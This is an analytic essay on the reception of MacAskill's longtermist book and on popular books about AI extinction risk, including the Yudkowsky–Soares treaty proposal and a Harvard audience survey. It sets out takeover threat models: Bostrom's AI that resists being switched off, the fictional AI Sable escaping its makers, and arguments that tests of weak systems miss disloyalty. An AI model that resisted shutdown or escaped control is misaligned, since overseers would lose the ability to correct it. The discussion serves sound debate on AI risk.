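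The launch left MacAskill more exposed. In an online discussion he opened on publication day, a supporter asked whether he spoke for effective altruism or only for himself. MacAskill replied that he considered himself an independent academic, but that many people saw him as the movement's representative and the magazine profiles would strengthen that impression. Someone else asked whether the team had a plan for bad publicity, and he said he would engage with serious critics but that it was often best to ignore people who misrepresented the ideas. He had hostile reviews in mind, and this approach was little help when FTX collapsed three months later.

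For a time MacAskill said very little in public. Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, an essay whose title reworks his book's to criticise him, begins with his silence on Twitter. A commenter on *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* says MacAskill told him that he had wanted to publish something about FTX, but that the board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's organisations, had stopped him.

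Interviewers turned from the distant future to the fraud at FTX. In 2022 the podcaster Sam Harris had talked to MacAskill about the book and moral progress. He invited him back in 2024, around the time a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. In Swell AI's *Transcript for #361 — Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, Harris mentions *What We Owe the Future* when he introduces MacAskill, then tells listeners that they won't discuss much philosophy and will instead conduct a "post-mortem" on FTX. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, a more recent interview, Mounk still asks about Bankman-Fried's motives.

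The book left the New York Times list two months before FTX collapsed, so FTX can't have been the cause. The collapse may well have reduced later sales, and it made the word "longtermism" harder to use in public. The argument that future people count is no less sound because one of its supporters was a criminal, but readers had better reason to doubt the judgement of a movement that had trusted him with so much of its funding.

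MacAskill was pleased with the launch and, when answering supporters' questions soon after publication, called its success surprising. He was happy with the book overall, although he found many things he wanted to change while recording the audiobook. His later explanations have mostly concerned people connected with the book. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, posted in April 2024, he defended a message he had sent Musk in March 2022 to put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, who was interested in Musk's plan to buy Twitter. He said he had only wanted to introduce the two men. He had kept in contact with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which at the time would have come to more than $100 billion.

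## What We Owe the Future: critics and replies

MacAskill summed up his case in three claims: future people matter morally, there may be a great many of them, and our actions can improve their lives. He called the claims simple and did not think them particularly controversial. The Oxford philosopher Plant (2023) disagreed in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. He had wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm, but he thought it far from obvious that people who may never exist matter morally, or that anybody can help them.

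### Is it a loss if happy people are never born?

Most people think a couple does nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child who would have been happy, and many would add that the world is no worse for it. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973 as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of trillions of future people would be no further loss.

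Plant thought MacAskill had treated this problem too lightly by comparing people far away in time with people far away in space. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but our choices determine whether most people of the distant future ever exist. It is hard to see how anyone can harm a person who never exists, and Plant illustrated this by asking whether we can harm a fictional character, James Bond.

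MacAskill gave several arguments against neutrality. *William MacAskill, What We Owe to the Future*, a review in a philosophy journal, traces the most sophisticated one to the philosopher John Broome. In rough outline, each life gets a score, where 0 is a life only just not worth living and 100 is the happiest possible. A couple could have a child with a painful illness, whose life would score 50, or wait and have a healthy child, whose life would score 80. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two births must be equally good. But having the healthy child is surely better.

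Defenders of neutrality can answer that having a child and having none are "on a par" rather than equally good, as two very different careers might be. A small pay rise makes a job as a lawyer better than it was, but need not make it better than a job as a musician. Likewise, having the healthy child can be better than having the ill one without being better than having no child.

Rejecting neutrality also has an awkward consequence. The simplest alternative is the total view, on which the population with the most total wellbeing is best. Five people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 500. So do 50,000 people at 0.01 each, whose lives are barely worth living, and adding one more such person would make theirs the better world. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

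People who refuse to add up wellbeing in this way can still reach the same conclusion by small steps. Scott Alexander set out the steps in Astral Codex Ten with billions of people, but this simpler version starts with five, each with a wellbeing score of 100. Adding five more at 80, who live on another planet and take nothing from anybody, seems harmless. Next, all ten move to 95. The first five lose a little, but the average rises from 90 to 95 and everyone is equal. Repeating the two moves gives 20 people at 90, then 40 at 85. After eighteen rounds there are about 1.3 million people at 10, and smaller steps can bring the score as close to 0 as you like.

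Alexander refused to follow the argument. He would rather say that creating happy people isn't praiseworthy, and if a philosopher proved that this also led to a terrible conclusion, he would switch to other principles or just keep the world he started with. He admitted that this was "anti-intellectual". His refusal is more reasonable than he made it sound, since someone can be surer that a conclusion is wrong than that every step towards it is right. But it doesn't identify the faulty step, and governments whose decisions affect how many people are born can't always refuse to take the first step.

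He also suggested a rule that it is neutral or slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. Rules like this have problems too. Suppose a theory subtracts 20 from each life's score before adding it to the total. Ten people at 15 then lower the total by 50, while one miserable person at −10 lowers it by only 30. By this theory, it is better to create the miserable person than ten people who are glad to be alive. MacAskill made the same kind of objection in the book.

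Budolfson and Spears write in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs show nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up at least one highly plausible principle. MacAskill was one of 29 scholars who signed a statement, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, which says that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, but does not say that the conclusion is true. Plant noted that people only need to announce that something shouldn't be controversial when it is controversial.

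The philosopher Kieran Setiya defended neutrality in "The New Moral Mathematics", his review for Boston Review. City Journal quotes his central point, that we should welcome people's existence once they are born but needn't think beforehand that their birth would improve the world. He also thought it natural to regard a disaster that killed 99% of people as almost as bad as extinction, whereas MacAskill, like Parfit, thought extinction much worse.

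In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell criticized Setiya for dismissing the total view because of its drawbacks without mentioning those of neutrality. If neutrality is right, a utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for the people now alive could make up for the loss of all future generations. Cleopatra could have justified the same trade two thousand years ago. Chappell added that nobody is neutral about extra time in their own life; if they were, they would have to regard an early death as harmless.

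Some readers of the post thought the Cleopatra example was unfair. We are horrified because we already exist and imagine losing our lives, but people who never exist lose nothing. A family line that ends because nobody in it wants children is not obviously a tragedy. Chappell's argument shows that neutrality has implications that are hard to accept, but it doesn't show that the total view is right, and Chappell himself hopes for some third theory.

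This dispute matters less than its length suggests, since people who accept neutrality can still want to protect everyone now alive and spare later generations from tyranny. They could also value the continuation of "the human story" regardless of how many people it contains. Long Now Boston quotes this alternative alongside its recommendation of Setiya's review, and it is close to Jonathan Schell's view. But people who accept neutrality can't accept that the number of people who would never be born makes extinction worse than almost any other disaster.

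### Can anyone steer the distant future?

MacAskill judged a historical change by multiplying how much better or worse it made the world, how long it lasted, and how far it depended on somebody's choices. The last factor is the hardest to establish. By this measure, a reform that improves life for a million years matters little if it would have happened a decade later anyway.

MacAskill's main example was the abolition of slavery. Alexander thought he had amply proved that campaigners ended slavery sooner. Britain's payments to slave owners in the 1830s came to 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, which is hard to explain as economic self-interest. But Alexander was unsure whether slavery would have survived until 1950 without those campaigners, let alone until today, because other activists might have taken up the cause.

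Plant doubted it too, since many people seem to have arrived at ideas like women's rights and animal rights at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which he considered generous, that would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is only 0.03% of the million years in the book's subtitle. Kelsey Piper, a journalist and effective altruist who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, argued that abolition was justified mostly by what it did for enslaved people and their children and grandchildren. It is therefore a poor example of an achievement that only a longtermist would have pursued.

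In NPR's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022), MacAskill gave a much older example. Early humans killed off giant ground sloths and armadillos the size of small cars, so the world has fewer large animals today. That effect has lasted, but the hunters did not intend it. The example shows that people can change the distant future, which few critics deny, but not that they can choose how it changes.

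Piper also wanted to know about the failures. MacAskill described people who changed the world for centuries, but didn't say how many others tried and failed, or founded institutions that later abandoned their founders' values. Without those cases, readers can't estimate the odds of success. Effective altruists had learned from global health charities how often a clever plan fails, even when researchers can measure the results within a year or two.

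MacAskill's best answer is that the present may be unusual, because advanced AI could make today's values permanent. Plant suspected special pleading, because people have always thought their own time was special, and pointed out that MacAskill had argued in an academic paper against the idea that we live at history's turning point. Rapid progress in AI since 2022 has made it easier to believe that the present is unusual, but whether AI would make anyone's values permanent is a separate and still speculative question.

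City Journal's reviewer replied more generally that anyone who supports a policy is predicting its effects, and that some predictions about the distant future are easy, such as that an asteroid impact would make extinction more likely. MacAskill recommended doing things that would help in many possible futures, keeping options open, and learning more. Plant answered that if longtermists take only precautions that are sensible anyway, it is hard to see what the "moral revolution" changes.

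The objection weakens the chapters on values much more than it weakens the case for preventing extinction. Whatever people want in ten thousand years, they will exist only if their ancestors survive. Piper gave better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new diseases as examples of practical work that people can do now.

### Does longtermism excuse neglect, or worse?

Setiya's review also gives an example, which Belshaw reproduces in *Population ethics*. Suppose you can either save a million lives today or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, with 8 trillion future lives at stake. The second option saves 8 million lives on average, so a utilitarian, who tries to maximise total wellbeing, should let the million die. If there were no other bad effects, a utilitarian should even be willing to kill them.

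Émile Torres thought this reasoning was dangerous in practice because a nearly infinite prize can make any present suffering look trivial and any means look justified. Torres, quoted in The New Republic, called longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology". Peter Singer, whose work had inspired MacAskill's, wrote in a passage Torres quotes in Salon that looking at today's problems in terms of existential risk "can shrink those problems to almost nothing", while justifying almost anything that improves humanity's odds of surviving and spreading beyond Earth.

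According to Torres, MacAskill told NPR that such criticism was "attacking a straw man". This is largely right as a defence of the book. Krister Bykvist's review of *What We Owe The Future* lists the limits MacAskill set: people may favour themselves and those close to them, they should never violate rights for the greater good, and morality never requires them to bring more happy people into existence. Torres's evidence also came mainly from other writers, and sometimes without its context. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres quoted Nick Bostrom describing a recoverable catastrophe as "a small misstep for mankind" but left out the next line, where Bostrom allowed that we should perhaps regard both kinds of catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

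Some of the other quotations are harder to dismiss. The New Republic cites a 2013 dissertation in which Nick Beckstead, an influential early longtermist, wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more of the innovation that shapes the future. The idea that longtermism could count against the global poor therefore appears in longtermist writing as well as in criticism of it.

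Bykvist liked the book but found a weakness in MacAskill's limits. MacAskill advises people who are unsure which moral theory is right to weigh each theory's verdict by how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose you are 99% confident in ordinary morality, which counts some act as a loss of 1,000, and give a 1% chance to a theory that counts it as a gain of a million because of its effect on future people. The weighted result is a gain of about 9,000, so a theory you think is almost certainly false decides what you do. MacAskill can insist that rights come first, but he then needs to explain why this method doesn't override them.

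The book is more likely to lead readers to neglect serious harms than to commit murder for the sake of the future. Setiya was alarmed by how little climate change worried MacAskill. MacAskill wrote that even with 15°C of warming, most regions would not become too hot for crops, while Setiya noted that the last time the world was 6°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, more than 90% of species died out. MacAskill was asking whether civilisation would survive, and he did not say that such warming would be tolerable. But a reader could easily come away less worried about climate change.

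The philosopher Alice Crary has long argued that effective altruists treat the symptoms of unjust institutions without changing the institutions themselves. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, extends this criticism to the AI industry and calls longtermism the main ideological tool with which AI companies launder their reputations. Companies may well use it that way, but MacAskill warned NPR in 2022 that advanced AI could concentrate power in the hands of a very small number of people, a message that AI companies would be unlikely to want.

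### Choosing a definition the public would like

The charge that MacAskill presented a milder view than he held rests largely on his 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which he was choosing between a mild and a strong meaning of "longtermism". In passages that Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali quote in Democracy, he preferred the mild meaning because it was "intuitively attractive to a significant proportion of the wider public", including policymakers and business leaders. He added that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if the public accepted it.

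Torres noted in Salon that MacAskill had also described the strong view as "probably right". An early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper defending that view contained the line "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers". They later removed it, and MacAskill told a reporter that they feared it was misleading. Reich and Manuali concluded that branding had determined the book's argument and that this could amount to deceiving readers.

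The post shows that public appeal was a main reason for the definition, but not that MacAskill hid the strong view. He wrote the post in public under his own name, published the paper a year before the book, and explained the difference between the two views in an appendix. A philosopher may defend a modest claim in one place and a bolder one in another, and MacAskill had a respectable reason for the mild meaning, since environmentalists and feminists don't claim that their cause matters more than everything else.

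Reich and Manuali make a stronger objection when they ask what anyone should do if they accept the mild version. Plant gave a parallel argument: philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better. It plainly doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key priority. Bykvist pointed out that under the Swedish constitution, public institutions are already meant to protect the environment for future generations. The book calls for a moral revolution but concedes that it is unclear how much people should give up for the future, which a reader deciding where to donate would want to know.

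Alexander wished MacAskill had been less agreeable. He thought that if future people matter, it isn't insensitive to help them even when this leaves people today somewhat worse off, and that MacAskill could have said so. Saying so would have made the book more candid, though probably less popular.

### Criticism from other effective altruists

Piper agreed with "99%" of MacAskill's worldview but had profoundly mixed feelings about the book. In a footnote, MacAskill gave a chance of around 3% that humanity would lose control of the future to AI this century. Toby Ord's figure was 10%, and Piper said most longtermists were substantially more pessimistic than MacAskill. Alexander reported in his notes on the book's reception that Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, put the risk from AI at 35%. Lifland also gave a 5% chance of dangerous technological stagnation, compared with MacAskill's 35%.

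These numbers matter because they change what people should work on. MacAskill thought people were more likely to learn to control an AI's goals and then give it the flawed values of the twenty-first century. If so, improving those values is urgent. Piper expected people to fail to control its goals at all, in which case better human values would make little difference to what the AI did. A newcomer who read only MacAskill would have struggled to guess that most longtermists in AI safety were worried about something else, or that many were frightened.

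MacAskill also gave readers an unnecessarily difficult reason to worry. Alexander pointed out that if AI might kill you and everyone you know within a few decades, you don't need to care about the year 30,000 to worry about it. The Bayesian Investor blog's review went further, suggesting that longtermism could easily distract people from that danger. Lifland thought the philosophy still mattered, because without it the case for putting existential risk ahead of other causes was less secure. A book about AI alone would also have covered little of what could go wrong if people kept control but used it badly.

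MacAskill has since written much more about AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They discussed AI takeover and seizures of power by people, as well as digital minds, which he had left out of *What We Owe the Future*. He also returned to population ethics in a textbook chapter, *Population ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023), which compares the total view with its main rivals.

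In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill still argued that improving the future humanity gets if it survives may matter more than survival itself. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected value of the future is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The comparison depends almost entirely on the guess of 10%, and Piper's 2022 question about how anyone would bring such a future about is still as hard to answer.

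### The reviews in the press

Newspapers and magazines reviewed the book more favorably than philosophers did. Crary (2023), a critic of the book, described the media attention as largely positive, and Plant called it "usually glowing". City Journal, whose reviewer defended MacAskill against most of his critics, quotes *The Guardian*'s praise for "a thrilling perspective for humanity".

The hostile reviewers attacked MacAskill's circle as much as his reasoning. Christine Emba wrote in *The Washington Post* that longtermism let wealthy elites avoid "actual living humans in need", since people who don't exist can't complain. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Barton Swaim was amused that a 35-year-old who had spent his life on campuses would make claims about the next million years. *The New Republic* dismissed much of MacAskill's advice as platitudes. Remarks about his age and admirers don't refute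 his argument, though Emba's point that future people can't object is fair.

Philosophers tended to admire the writing and dispute the premises. Regina Rini, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, found the book "more clever than wise". Bykvist judged it favourably overall. Plant, reviewing it a year after the launch, found it joyful and even moving to read. He compared MacAskill to a cheerful Victorian explorer recruiting for a trip to El Dorado, and said he wished him luck but would not go.

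## Books about extinction by AI, from Superintelligence (2014) to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

John Leslie, Martin Rees and Toby Ord each covered AI as one of many dangers, as did *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom co-edited in 2008. In 2014 Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which was about AI alone. Several other authors followed him, partly because AI kept improving. It is also easier to campaign about one danger than about the eleven in Ord's table, and a warning about the next few decades doesn't depend on longtermism.

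### Superintelligence and its famous readers

Bostrom argued that once AI reached human level, a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than people at almost everything, would probably follow surprisingly quickly. It could be dangerous without being hostile. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you have more resources and nobody can switch you off, so this AI would resist attempts to stop it and might turn the whole Earth into computing equipment. Bostrom concluded that people had to learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one.

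Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their servant. One sparrow wants to work out how to tame an owl first, but the others think finding an owl egg will be hard enough and set off to look for one. Bostrom dedicated the book to the worried sparrow.

*Superintelligence* came from a university press, and even some favourable reviewers found it hard to read. It still reached number 17 on the New York Times list of science bestsellers for August 2014. Elon Musk helped that month by recommending it in a tweet that made headlines for calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" the book, and Sam Altman wrote the same year that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

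Superintelligence reached unusually powerful readers in Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but the result was hardly what someone who shared Bostrom's worries would have wanted. In December 2015 they co-founded OpenAI, which became one of the leading companies in the race to build more capable AI. They might well have founded it even if they hadn't read Bostrom.

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) described a wide range of futures with advanced AI, some of them very good. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals and build ones that are unsure what people want and have to learn it.

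### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence for longer than any of them. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, to build a superintelligence. He soon decided that building one would be disastrous and set out to make the technology safe. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, he also helped start the race he now warns about by playing a part in Peter Thiel's early investment in the AI company DeepMind.

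By 2022 Yudkowsky had nearly given up. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April that year he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". MIRI then moved from technical research to raising the alarm. Its main effort was a short book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who had previously worked at Microsoft and Google.

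In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say they are not exaggerating. The claim does not cover today's chatbots, and it leaves open that people might one day build a superintelligence safely if they understood AI much better.

The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers grow these systems rather than designing them like ordinary software. They write a training program, which adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can read them well enough to explain most of what the system does. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife in 2023, there was no faulty line of code for engineers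 to find.

The next step in the argument is that training tends to produce systems that pursue goals persistently, because they do better at hard tasks. Companies also want such systems, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that firms are spending billions of dollars to get "AI employees" that can act independently. But training selects for good behaviour, which many different goals can produce while the system is weak. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners with almost none. An AI with new options might similarly satisfy its drives in ways its makers never intended, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that its goals would match human values.

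*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI would not need to hate people to wipe them out. The book says that an AI with strange goals would have no more reason to keep a world full of flourishing people than people have to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones, and that it would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need.

They then argue that humanity would lose the conflict. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, can't predict which moves will beat them but can be almost sure of losing. The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity, though they present it as only one way things could go. They also don't expect testing to help much, because tests on an AI too weak to take over can't reliably show what a stronger one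 would do, and there would be no second attempt if the stronger one were dangerous.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

If all this is right, it makes no difference whether an American company, a Chinese one or a careful one builds superintelligence first, so everybody has to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, when the leading companies were training their models on tens of thousands of chips.

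MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book, gives sample legal text, although its writers say they are not well versed in international law. In Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Nobody knows which advance would be the last before superintelligence, so countries would also have to forbid work that brought it materially closer. MIRI does not want to stop self-driving cars or narrow AI tools for medical research.

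MIRI's governance researchers published a longer version in November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research, potentially for decades. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also ask what governments should do if the chance of human extinction is "only" 10%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

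Both statements are much weaker than the book's title, which makes the case for the treaty easier to defend. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that a superintelligence would have badly wrong goals, an 80% chance that, if so, nobody would notice and fix the problem in time, and an 80% chance that it would then defeat humanity. The chance of all three happening is about 51%. This reader should reject "everyone dies" as a prediction but could still reasonably want the treaty.

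### Endorsements, pre-orders and sales

Soares announced the book in May 2025, four months before publication. He thought many people were alarmed about AI but afraid of sounding alarmist, and he hoped a blunt book from a major publisher would make the subject easier to talk about. The British edition had its own subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, and its publisher was equally blunt, telling readers that Yudkowsky and Soares would explain why superintelligent AI was "a global suicide bomb".

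*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had such an alarming title that it needed respectable people to vouch for it. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a Nobel-winning economist and former head of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church and several former national security officials. The actor Stephen Fry said he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it. MIRI's "'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' release day!" also lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, and Fiona Hill, who had worked on the White House National Security Council, as endorsers.

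This list is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right. MIRI staff mostly chose people whose endorsement they thought would help, and readers who disliked the book could simply not reply. A supporter with a well-connected childhood friend helped get a copy to Bernanke. Some endorsers did not accept the book's main claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". The security expert Bruce Schneier called the book sober and highly readable, but in 2023 he had written that he did not think AI could cause extinction. The endorsements do show that such people no longer thought it embarrassing to appear on the cover.

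MIRI asked supporters to pre-order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as MacAskill's team had done for his book, and rewarded them with two online question sessions with the authors. In the book's newsletter, MIRI invited readers with design skills to enter a competition to make the advertisements. The publisher had told Soares that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of becoming a bestseller. Shortly before the launch, a supporter reported from one of the question sessions that there were about 5,000.

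The book became a bestseller anyway. It ranked number 7 for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction on the New York Times lists for 5 October, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* (IABIED stands for the book's title). Zvi noted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had also reached number 8 for nonfiction in Apple's bookshop and number 2 in Britain.

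*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was missing from the hardcover nonfiction top ten that Publishers Weekly (2025) compiled from BookScan data for the book's first week on sale. The list differs from the New York Times list partly because the Times puts advice books and cookbooks on a separate list. About half of the Publishers Weekly titles were of that kind, including three cookbooks and a book about a diet based on the Bible.

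Neither the publisher nor MIRI seems to have released a sales total for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill's book had sold about 11,400 American hardcovers when it reached number 7 on the hardcover list in 2022, so around ten thousand is a reasonable guess for the newer book's first-week sales, though the number needed for a given place varies a good deal from week to week. Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect to make money. MIRI (2025) said in its December fundraising appeal that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total that year, which gives an upper limit on what the launch could have cost it in 2025.

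Many more people heard the authors than bought the book. MIRI counted millions of views for their interviews, which ranged from Ezra Klein's podcast to that of Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, used readings of the book to recruit support for a treaty. Its *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page lists eight such events in Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia between 22 September and 20 October. People who attend these readings are probably worried already, but a campaign also needs to persuade worried people to act.

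### The reviews

Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts, though he hoped the authors were wrong. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

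Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case based on evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint in November. They have an obvious interest in the answer, since they work on AI and critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but they could still be right. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from analogies and from much weaker systems. Their case depends heavily on how well those carry over to a superintelligence.

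Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, doubted that Yudkowsky's older arguments carried over well to current AI, even though she worries about superintelligence herself. In *More Was Possible*, she points out that he had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand. That makes it odd that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies so much on the fact that companies now grow them. Collier thinks that growing them might even help, because the systems absorb human values from the human writing they learn from. The Bing chatbot, for example, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is recognizably human, and companies have since made such open hostility extremely rare.

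William MacAskill also wrote a critical review of the book, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger responded in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger argued that companies' fixes tend to hide problems without removing the cause. For example, researchers train a model to avoid some behaviour, and the behaviour returns when a user switches to Portuguese.

MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was misleading because AI developers have tools that evolution lacked. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had suggested in 2022 that animal breeding was a better comparison. He thought that people who carefully bred a species for friendliness would probably get friendly animals, though the method might fail once the animals became far cleverer than the breeders. Bensinger agreed that developers have better tools than evolution did, but doubted that the tools would be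 good enough for companies in a race. He also said the book used evolution to illustrate a difficulty and did not rest its whole case on it.

Collier objected mainly to the claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". This would follow if AI leapt suddenly from below the human level to far above it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each generation and correct their mistakes before the next. Yet Collier found that the book's introduction has only two sentences about a sudden leap, and that the book never explains why one is likely.

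Yudkowsky answered that his argument did not depend on a sudden leap. Bensinger added that in the book's story, Sable takes over after AI has stalled at around the human level. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The slow growth doesn't protect the ruler, because a general who is loyal with a small army may not stay loyal with a large one. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, also defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier replied in the comments on that post that the case might be plausible without a sudden leap, but she could not see how it was certain.

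The example of the general shows that slow progress is not enough to make tests reliable. But a ruler can watch many generals at once, and some of the disloyal ones will move too early and fail. The ruler would learn something from each failure. It is hard to know whether AI developers would learn enough from such failures and slow down when they saw them, and Collier is right that the book gives readers too little help in judging this.

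Fewer people supported the proposed ban than the warning. In *Wired*, Steven Levy found the book's remedies even less likely than software killing everyone. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris called the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience but thought the last part was "pretty bad". He recommended the book although he was not persuaded of its thesis.

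MacAskill was more worried about what readers would do with it. He thought a worldwide ban was extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could stop the leading companies while those behind them caught up. He put the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40% and wanted many smaller measures, an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He described talking to somebody who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety but was annoyed by the whole subject because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI for good. MacAskill suspected that an earlier *Time* article by Yudkowsky had given that impression.

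Bensinger replied that a proposal can stay unrealistic because everyone keeps calling it unrealistic. He also asked whether MacAskill would let his family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. This is a good argument for great caution, but as MacAskill pointed out, the book doesn't argue that the risk is 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares chose to argue for near-certainty, though the public might have found a 10% risk alarming enough.

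Bensinger had entered the exchange believing that MacAskill opposed government monitoring of AI chips and wanted companies to race ahead. MacAskill denied both, said it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down, and called the present situation crazy. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident in his reading of the review.

### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

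Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, and the organisers surveyed the audience before and after. No one seems to have surveyed an audience this way for Schell, Rees or Ord. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

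Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this means only that the middle estimate moved up one range. Because estimates were grouped into ranges, a change from 59% to 61% would have counted as 20 points.

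People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Two people are far too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing, and experts had presumably heard most of it already. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, and the hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

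Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The audience was unusual. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median answer of 5%. The median at Harvard was 50% before Soares spoke. That 45-point gap is more than twice the rise in the median during the event, and much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with this title. More than half of the audience is also missing from the results, including 40 people who answered before the talk but not after it. If they were less impressed than the rest, or left early, the true average change was smaller.

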